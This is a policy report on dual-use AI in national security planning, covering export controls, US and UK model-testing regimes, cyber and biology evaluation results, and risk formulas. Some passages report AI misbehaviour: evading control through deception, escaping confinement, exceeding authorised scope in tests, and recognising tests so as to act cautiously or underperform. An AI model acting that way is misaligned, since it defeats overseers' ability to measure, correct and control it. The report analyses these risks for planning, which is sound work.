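# Dual-use risks of advanced AI in national security planning

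## What dual-use AI means and how national security planning works

Dual-use AI is AI that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes, or for both civilian and military ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital secure its network or help a criminal break into it. National security planning is how a government decides which dangers to prepare for and what to spend on them. The two subjects became more closely linked from 2023, when the British and American governments set up institutes to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous abilities. A state that wants these models for its own analysts, soldiers and industries must expect its adversaries to want them too, so its planners have to consider how both might use them.

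### Two senses of "dual use"

The older sense of "dual use" comes from arms control. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and used the term in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. The meaning has since widened. Under US export rules, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*. The European Union defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*.

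Governments control dual-use goods by licensing their export. The EU passed its first laws on such exports in 1994, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021), and now lists controlled items in ten categories, which cover goods such as nuclear materials, computers, lasers and avionics. To sell a listed item outside the EU, a firm must get a licence, tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what, and keep its records for five years. Unlisted items also need a licence if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Licensing works well when officials can describe an item in advance and know who will receive it.

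The sense now applied to AI starts from what a model can do, whoever holds it. NIST's *dual-use foundation model*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives a definition that NIST elsewhere credits to Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. To qualify, a model must have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a wide range of applications. It must also perform well, or need only easy modification to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

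- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

A model with dangerous capabilities counts as dual-use even if safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. The last example has no counterpart in export law, where the danger always comes from the buyer rather than the goods.

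The term "dual-use" has no settled place in law when applied to AI. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier model" based on cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets this as treating advanced AI like the sensors and lasers that export controls already cover. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that the EU's AI Act does not use the term "dual-use" for AI models.

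### Why a model is harder to handle than a centrifuge or a pathogen

An inspector who finds a hall full of gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes, can easily list their possible purposes, which are making reactor fuel or making a bomb. A frontier model has too many possible uses to list this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, observes that systems that write working code also help people create malware. Systems that summarise scientific literature might help someone plan an attack. Export rules are poorly suited to such general-purpose systems. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, cover software made specifically for weapons development and exempt software that is generally available to the public. A general-purpose model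 that anyone can download might fall outside these controls on both counts.

A model can also spread beyond its developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Pathogens also multiply, but someone who steals one has to keep it alive, grow it and avoid infection, while someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) mainly needs computers to run them on. Some developers release their models' weights publicly, and nobody can recall them afterward. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) takes it as obvious that bad actors will remove an open-weight model's guardrails and retrain it on malicious data. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least monitor how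 people use the model.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to an AI developer, ostensibly over the cyber risks of making its system generally available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. (The Congressional Research Service mentions the government's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.) Export licensing depends on a border, which is hard to identify for an online service with users all over the world.

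Developers do not fully know what their models can do. A centrifuge's designers choose its speed and output, but new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably in an AI model, and tests before release do not reliably predict what it will do in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Officials may therefore be unable to put such a capability on a control list until someone discovers it.

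Finally, private companies build these systems, whereas states built the first nuclear weapons and knew what they had. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that one of the challenges with frontier AI is that government is not the developer. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold important information, and Zelikow and colleagues argue that governments therefore need their own capacity to evaluate the worst risks. They also concede that agencies may lack the expertise and infrastructure to do all of that work alone.

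### Model capability in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High, one level down, only that February. These are the company's own classifications, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The position is less clear in biology and chemistry. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. More broadly, *Frontier AI Safety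 and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, finds that some systems match or exceed human baselines on particular kinds of task. Some of the newest models are not publicly available. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, 9to5Google reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

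### Four sources of risk

People who discuss AI risk used to divide it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harms that nobody intends and no malfunction causes. Loss of control has since become a separate category, which makes four sources of risk.

The simplest kind of risk is misuse, in which a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by running phishing attacks with synthetic voices and faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

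In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody wanted. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this case to show that even a failure that seems technical can stem from competition.

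Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control, so they cannot simply switch it off and repair it as they could a machine after an ordinary accident. Mitre gives the example of a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement and operates across cyberspace as an independent actor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios but were improving in relevant areas. That judgement was based on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for the incidents of summer 2026.

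The last source of risk is a shift in power or stability that no single actor intends. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. AI that sifts sensor data much faster might let one state track another's missile submarines. The second state, fearing for its deterrent, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its leaders wanted only to defend themselves. War could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the plausibility of this scenario remains to be seen, but it shows why planners cannot consider only malicious users and faulty machines, since replacing one reckless person with a careful one would barely reduce the danger.

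Published lists categorise AI risks differently. Under "systemic risks", the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses effects of wide deployment such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement, which are quite different from threats to nuclear stability. Zelikow and colleagues say the US government should evaluate two threats: hostile use and loss of control. Mitre's testimony lists five problems, three of which concern power among states: a sudden "wonder weapon", a change in the global balance of power and an unstable race. The other two are AI that teaches amateurs to make weapons and AI that acts independently. None of the five covers ordinary accidents such as the Uber crash.

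### The planning cycle

On paper, national security planning goes round in five steps, and each hands its product to the next.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Joint Intelligence Committee, with the Joint Intelligence Organisation |
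| Risk assessment | Department of Homeland Security; for AI models, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cabinet Office; for AI models, the AI Security Institute |
| Strategy | President and National Security Council; Department of Defense | Prime Minister and National Security Council; Ministry of Defence |
| Budget and forces | Office of Management and Budget, Department of Defense, Congress | Treasury, Ministry of Defence, Parliament |
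| Review | Congressional committees, Government Accountability Office, inspectors general | Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, Intelligence and Security Committee, National Audit Office |

Intelligence analysts begin by judging what other states and groups can do and intend to do. Most of this work stays secret, though the US agencies publish a yearly summary, most recently the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. Monitoring well-known companies' products covers only part of what analysts need to know about AI. Zelikow and colleagues warn that hostile states may develop models by approaches quite different from those of private firms in the free world, and tests of commercial models would reveal little about such models.

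Risk assessment estimates how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do at home, which analysts of foreign threats do not. The same hacker, for example, is a bigger risk to a country whose hospitals run unpatched software. British officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the most severe version they judge plausible enough to plan for, and place the risks on one chart. The United States spreads this work across departments.

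Political leaders set strategy by choosing which risks to reduce, which to accept and which tools to use. The White House issues a National Security Strategy, and the Pentagon writes a National Defense Strategy to match. Mitre, who works at the research institute RAND, told senators that the National Defense Strategy would have to address the effects of advanced AI on cyber operations and every other domain. Leaders also need to practice responding to events that the strategy doesn't cover. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises for this purpose, named for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that reaches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. The exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, its cabinet-level members, who must recommend a government response.

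The Pentagon programmes its spending five years ahead, while OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks, including setting up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, but provided no new funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads on the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 financial year.

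In the review step, auditors and legislators check whether the spending achieved the strategy's goals, and their findings should inform the next round of assessments. Elections can cut this cycle short. Executive Order 14110, for example, lasted less than fifteen months, which left little time to learn whether it worked.

### What "integrated" means

Planners call an assessment integrated in two senses, and a document can easily satisfy one and fail the other.

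One sense concerns the instruments of state power, which American planners sort into diplomatic, informational, military and economic. The June 2026 directive shows why they belong together, because the Commerce Department used an export control, an economic instrument, for a cyber security purpose, and the effects reached foreign governments. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that access to frontier models is a privilege granted by the producing state, and that a country which relies on foreign-controlled models to defend its critical infrastructure has a serious national security exposure. Also in June, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Within weeks, the same government was restricting frontier AI, buying it and promoting the industry that sells it, and an official who studied only the cyber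 risk would miss the buying and the promotion.

The other sense concerns kinds of hazard. The assessor rates cyberattacks, pandemics, floods and industrial accidents on common scales of likelihood and impact so that ministers can compare them, and then asks how they might combine, for example if a cyberattack shut down hospital computers during an epidemic. AI is hard to place in such a ranking because it can be a hazard of its own, as in loss of control, but often changes the likelihood of existing hazards. Zelikow and colleagues give the example of AI making less-skilled hackers more productive, so that many more people can cause harm that once required an expert. An assessor who lists AI only as a separate hazard will miss this effect, and one who also raises the estimate for every other hazard may count the same danger twice.

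Published assessments tend to consider some issues together and omit others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* covers risks from crime to human extinction and examines the readiness of 24 countries, but excludes military settings. Zelikow and colleagues set aside the question of how the US military should adapt to AI. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks malicious attacks, accidents and natural disasters together, but the full version is secret and only a shorter version, the National Risk Register, is public.

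## How governments test what a model can do

To judge how much AI changes the risk of a cyberattack on hospitals, an assessor first needs to know what the models can do. Governments find this out through capability evaluations, and two bodies run most of the publicly known ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science ministry. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on companies agreeing to provide access.

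CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI is a small office with a lot of testing to do. It has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Other governments are starting to build their own capacity. For example, Germany's National Security Council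 decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI security institute, according to LawAI.

### From access to report

To evaluate a model, testers first need access to it. They can query it on the company's servers or run a copy on a government-controlled network. Using the company's servers is simpler, but the company may see every question, which is a problem if the questions draw on secret intelligence. Running a copy on a government network avoids that problem, but the agency must then protect an extremely valuable file. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified environments.

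Developers frequently give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards, CAISI told reporters, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Testers need to know whether the model could write an attack program, for example, because someone may later steal the weights or find a way around the refusals. If the model refuses, they learn only that its refusal training works on that request. Testers can examine the safeguards separately by trying to defeat them on the version the public will use.

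Testers also use question sets. They put the same few hundred or few thousand questions to each model, score the answers and compare the scores with those of human experts. These tests are cheap and quick to repeat, so they are good for spotting changes from one model to the next. But a model that answers correctly may still be unable to do the work, and a set loses its value if its questions leak into training data.

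Testing a model on a simulated network comes closer to having it do the actual work. Engineers build a set of computers that resembles a company's network, place the model inside it with ordinary software tools and a goal, and record how far it gets without human help. The record of each step matters as much as the final result, because an agent can reach the right result after making a serious mistake on the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight.

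Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the best other tools. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, so the two groups should not differ in any other way that matters. These trials give planners the most direct evidence of uplift, but they are also the slowest and most expensive tests. Recruiting participants and having them complete weeks of tasks can take longer than a developer takes to release its next model.

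Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can fix problems before release, and to the agencies that must prepare for the model. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urges the government to set clear expectations for how companies act on the findings before they release a model. Without such expectations, a company may release the model without acting on the findings. CAISI used to make some of its results public. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, cites news reports that the administration asked CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

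### Executive Order 14409

Until June 2026, American testing relied on CAISI's separate agreements with each company. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the leading role to the NSA, the Defense Department's code-breaking and electronic intelligence service.

Much of the order concerns defence. Section 2 directs agencies to harden their own systems and to help others, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cyber security tools. These tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". So the government wants some of the models it considers most dangerous to reach small organisations with weak defences before attackers get something similar.

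Clause (a) of Section 3 requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department. The section does not name CAISI, but the agencies must consult the head of its parent institute, NIST. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the government.

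Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". And it can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for who may be a partner. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could offer a week and still take part.

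Under clause (c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. The remaining sections direct prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking and include the usual statement that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputed the NSA's decision could not rely on the order to sue.

Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues welcomed the order but found its scope too narrow. Theo Bearman wants the threshold to account for CBRN abilities and a model's ability to carry out AI research by itself. The definition would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at biology. O'Brien wants the benchmark to cover models that a company never intends to release, since companies use their most capable models internally first, sometimes for a long time. The Congressional Research Service lists further ways a voluntary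 scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problems.

### What the government has done since

The government began restricting models before it had a framework for testing them. On 26 June, soon after the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

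The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was complete. It did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing, or when companies would begin (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said only that the framework had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

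That same month the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. This is probably because early access gives trusted partners little advantage if everyone can download the model on release day. But a warning before release is most useful for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in August that the agency wanted access to all the models. He did not say whether any company had yet given it an unreleased one.

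By September, OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the process productive (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or reveal who participated, so outsiders cannot tell how many reviews have taken place.

The new process also affected Britain's AISI, the better-funded of the two institutes, which for some weeks could not be sure of getting the models it exists to test. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which follows a report by Politico. AISI had tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1. On 12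 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

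CAISI lost two directors between April and July. The administration hired the first in April and dismissed him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. By October the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the change could let political appointees alter or mute inconvenient findings. Others expected it to bring the office more influence and perhaps more money.

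The strongest claims about the NSA's role came out in December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He also reports that officials asked companies to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption after at least three companies reported faster progress than expected, and says it is unclear whether all of them paused. VandeHei does not name his sources or the models, so outsiders cannot check his account. If he is right, some developers now need the government's consent in practice, although clause (c) disclaims any such requirement.

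Commentators on the American right and left had already reached that conclusion. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval system in all but name, and cited the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made much the same case in August. The June restrictions show that the government can use other powers, such as export controls, and a company that has seen them used has good reason to volunteer. This does not prove that any particular developer took part under pressure, but it does mean that companies are less free to refuse than the order's voluntary terms suggest.

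### The argument over secret criteria

Hickok objects that nobody outside the process can check it. Academic researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. A developer's own staff who lack security clearance may not know either. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials work from published criteria and leave records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. She also believes that freedom of information requests will not obtain the criteria. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy is testing this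 by suing to enforce its request for the framework.

Hickok herself makes a good case for secrecy, arguing that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer who knew the exact tasks could also train a model to score just below the threshold. Published tests tend to become less reliable as their contents end up in training data.

But this reply covers only the contents of the test, and is no reason to hide which sorts of model the framework covers, how many the NSA has reviewed or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their attack benchmarks classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review. Secrecy also disadvantages some companies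 more than others. A firm that has read the rules can plan a release around them, but the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies concerned, and do not depend on money from AI companies. The government would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but the proposal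 answers the secrecy argument better than a demand to publish everything.

Companies that signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays is in a weaker position than a government tester, and its audit would not settle whether the NSA had judged a model correctly.

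### Three results and how testers got them

AISI has published far more about its cyber tests than the NSA has. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 runs, and that it averaged 22 steps per run. In May, a later version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

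Ten runs are too few to establish a doubling within a month. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). There is better evidence that a model can now complete an attack of this length, which none had done before April.

AISI also tracks how quickly this ability grows. It estimates how long each of many cyber tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, called the model's time horizon. In late 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling about every eight months, or growing slightly less than threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year.

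*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, found that the newest models were above even the faster trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months on a separate set of mostly software tasks from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The rough agreement suggests that the speed is not specific to AISI's own tasks. However, the human times are partly estimates, and adding one more model can substantially change a trend fitted to a handful of leading models. A planner can safely treat a test result from last year as out of date, but projecting the trend three years ahead would be much riskier.

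The evidence in biology seems to point in a different direction. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group had access to leading models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

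The trial was too small to show that AI does not help amateurs, though some took it as evidence of that. The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better in four of the five tasks. In one of them, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that was close to statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a large help. The trial does make it hard to believe that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

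### What a test cannot show

A model that succeeds at a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure shows only that testers did not get it to succeed with the instructions, tools and computing time they used. Better tools or a longer run may bring out an ability the model already had, so planners should treat a score as a minimum. Short deadlines make this problem worse, and Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allowed them. A government tester has at most 30 days under the order, while a hostile intelligence service that had stolen the weights could keep trying for years.

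Tests can also become too easy. A network attack that no model can finish can still rank models by how far they get. Once models finish it in most runs, it cannot distinguish a good attacker from an exceptional one, and testers have to build something harder. Building a realistic network takes months, about as long as AISI estimates it takes models to double the length of the tasks they can complete. Agencies could easily end up reporting that a model has passed every test they have without knowing how much more it can do.

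A more troubling problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave more cautiously than it would in real use, or perform below its ability. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and check the model's recorded steps for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is reliable if the model gives no sign. The problem is probably worst in tests for loss of control, because testers have to watch a model to learn what it would choose to do when nobody is watching.

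Test results can also overstate or understate what a model could do in real conditions. AISI's simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded bank would be a harder target. Many real targets are easier, though. Christopher Covino, one of Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues, points out that unpatched software, badly configured systems and weak passwords are widespread at utilities, hospitals and schools. The participants in the biology trial were novices working alone for a limited time, so their results are a poor guide to what a trained team could do with the same models.

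## From a test result to an estimate of risk

A planner responsible for hospital security cannot tell from Claude Mythos Preview's success in AISI's simulated network attack how likely an attack on a hospital is this year, or how much harm it would do. She also needs to know whether anyone who wants to attack hospitals can get hold of such a model, whether the target has weaknesses the model can exploit, and what harm would follow. An account of who might cause harm, by what route and against what target is called a threat model. The same test score can imply different risks under different threat models. An intelligence service with hundreds of expert hackers may gain little from the model except speed. A small criminal gang may become able to try attacks it could not have managed before, though it may still choose card fraud because it is easier.

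*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study produced with the Future of Life Institute, reports that current models are often capable but unreliable, so a model may solve a hard problem once and then fail on a closely related one. Unreliability is usually a bigger handicap for defenders than for attackers. If an attack works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success, but no hospital would accept security software that caught only 30% of intrusions. The attacker's real chances are probably lower, because failed attempts may alert the defenders. Even so, a planner who judges a model by whether it is reliable enough to buy will underestimate the danger.

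### The threat-vulnerability-consequence formula

Security planners commonly combine the missing pieces with a simple formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the likelihood of an attack, or the number of attempts expected in a year. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm per year.

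The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given height, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that height, and the consequence is the damage to whatever lies behind it. Analysts have decades of river records to work from, and building a levee does not affect how much it rains. The US Department of Homeland Security has applied the same formula to terrorism, but analysts have no comparable record of attacks, and attackers can change their plans in response to defenses.

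An invented example shows how the formula works for AI. Suppose criminals make ten serious attempts a year to shut down a country's hospital networks, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200 million. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $100 million a year. The table shows what happens as first the attackers and then the defenders start to use AI.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
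|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 10 | 5% | $200 million | $100 million |
| AI makes attackers more successful | 10 | 15% | $200 million | $300 million |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 20 | 15% | $200 million | $600 million |
| Defenders adopt AI as well | 20 | 6% | $200 million | $240 million |

In the last row, the defenders have brought the success rate almost back to its original level, but the expected loss is still 2.4 times the original because there are twice as many attempts. To get back to $100 million a year, they could cut the success rate to 2.5%, or leave it at 6% and reduce the loss from each success to about $83 million, perhaps by keeping backups that let hospitals reopen sooner. A capability evaluation would help the planner estimate only the success rate, and she would still have to allow for the difference between a simulated network and a real hospital.

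The expected loss also leaves out how the losses are distributed. An average of $100 million a year could mean a $200 million loss every other year or a $100 billion loss once every thousand years. A health ministry could budget for the first but would need a different kind of preparation for the second.

A real planner would not know any of these figures exactly, either. Suppose she expects 10 to 40 attempts a year, a success rate of 5% to 30%, and a loss of $50 million to $500 million from each success. The lowest figures give an expected loss of $25 million a year, and the highest give $6 billion, 240 times as much. The National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or even more, is not uncommon in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards. An assessment of AI-enabled attacks is unlikely to be more precise.

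### How AI changes each factor

AI can change all three factors at once, and it can help either attackers or defenders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short companion to the larger study, uses cyberattacks as an example. AI tools speed up attacks, from reconnaissance to writing exploit code, and reduce the time, money and expertise required. The threat grows even if no one becomes more malicious, because people who already wanted to attack hospitals become able to do so. Defenders have fewer ways to reduce the threat. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but that doesn't stop criminals who run the model on their own computers.

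AI can increase or reduce vulnerability. An attacker can use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software or to write a convincing email to one of its nurses. The software's maker can use the same model to find the flaw first and fix it, although this protects only the hospitals that install the fix. Hospitals can also make themselves more vulnerable by adopting AI. *Converging Risks* warns that AI makes systems more complex and harder to understand, and that people may become complacent about checking AI as it becomes more reliable.

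The consequences of a cyberattack depend on how far it spreads and how quickly people respond. The NotPetya malware spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target. AI could make attacks unfold faster, leaving less time to contain them. It could also help defenders notice an intrusion, isolate the affected machines and restore them.

The formula is mainly useful for showing planners that they can choose which factor to work on. The federation's study gives the example of polio. The virus still exists, but vaccination greatly reduced the risk by making people less vulnerable. Cold War governments set up hotlines to make themselves less vulnerable to misunderstandings, and later agreed to limit the size of their arsenals to reduce the consequences of a war.

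### Why multiplying the factors can mislead

Multiplying separate estimates of each factor can give the wrong answer even if every estimate is right on average. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its components.

Multiplying average probabilities can misstate risk when the probabilities are correlated. Suppose the probability of an attack and the probability that it succeeds are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each averages 0.5, so a planner who multiplies the averages gets 0.25. But if the two always move together, their product is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, which averages 0.41. If they always move in opposite directions, the product is always 0.09, less than a quarter of 0.41.

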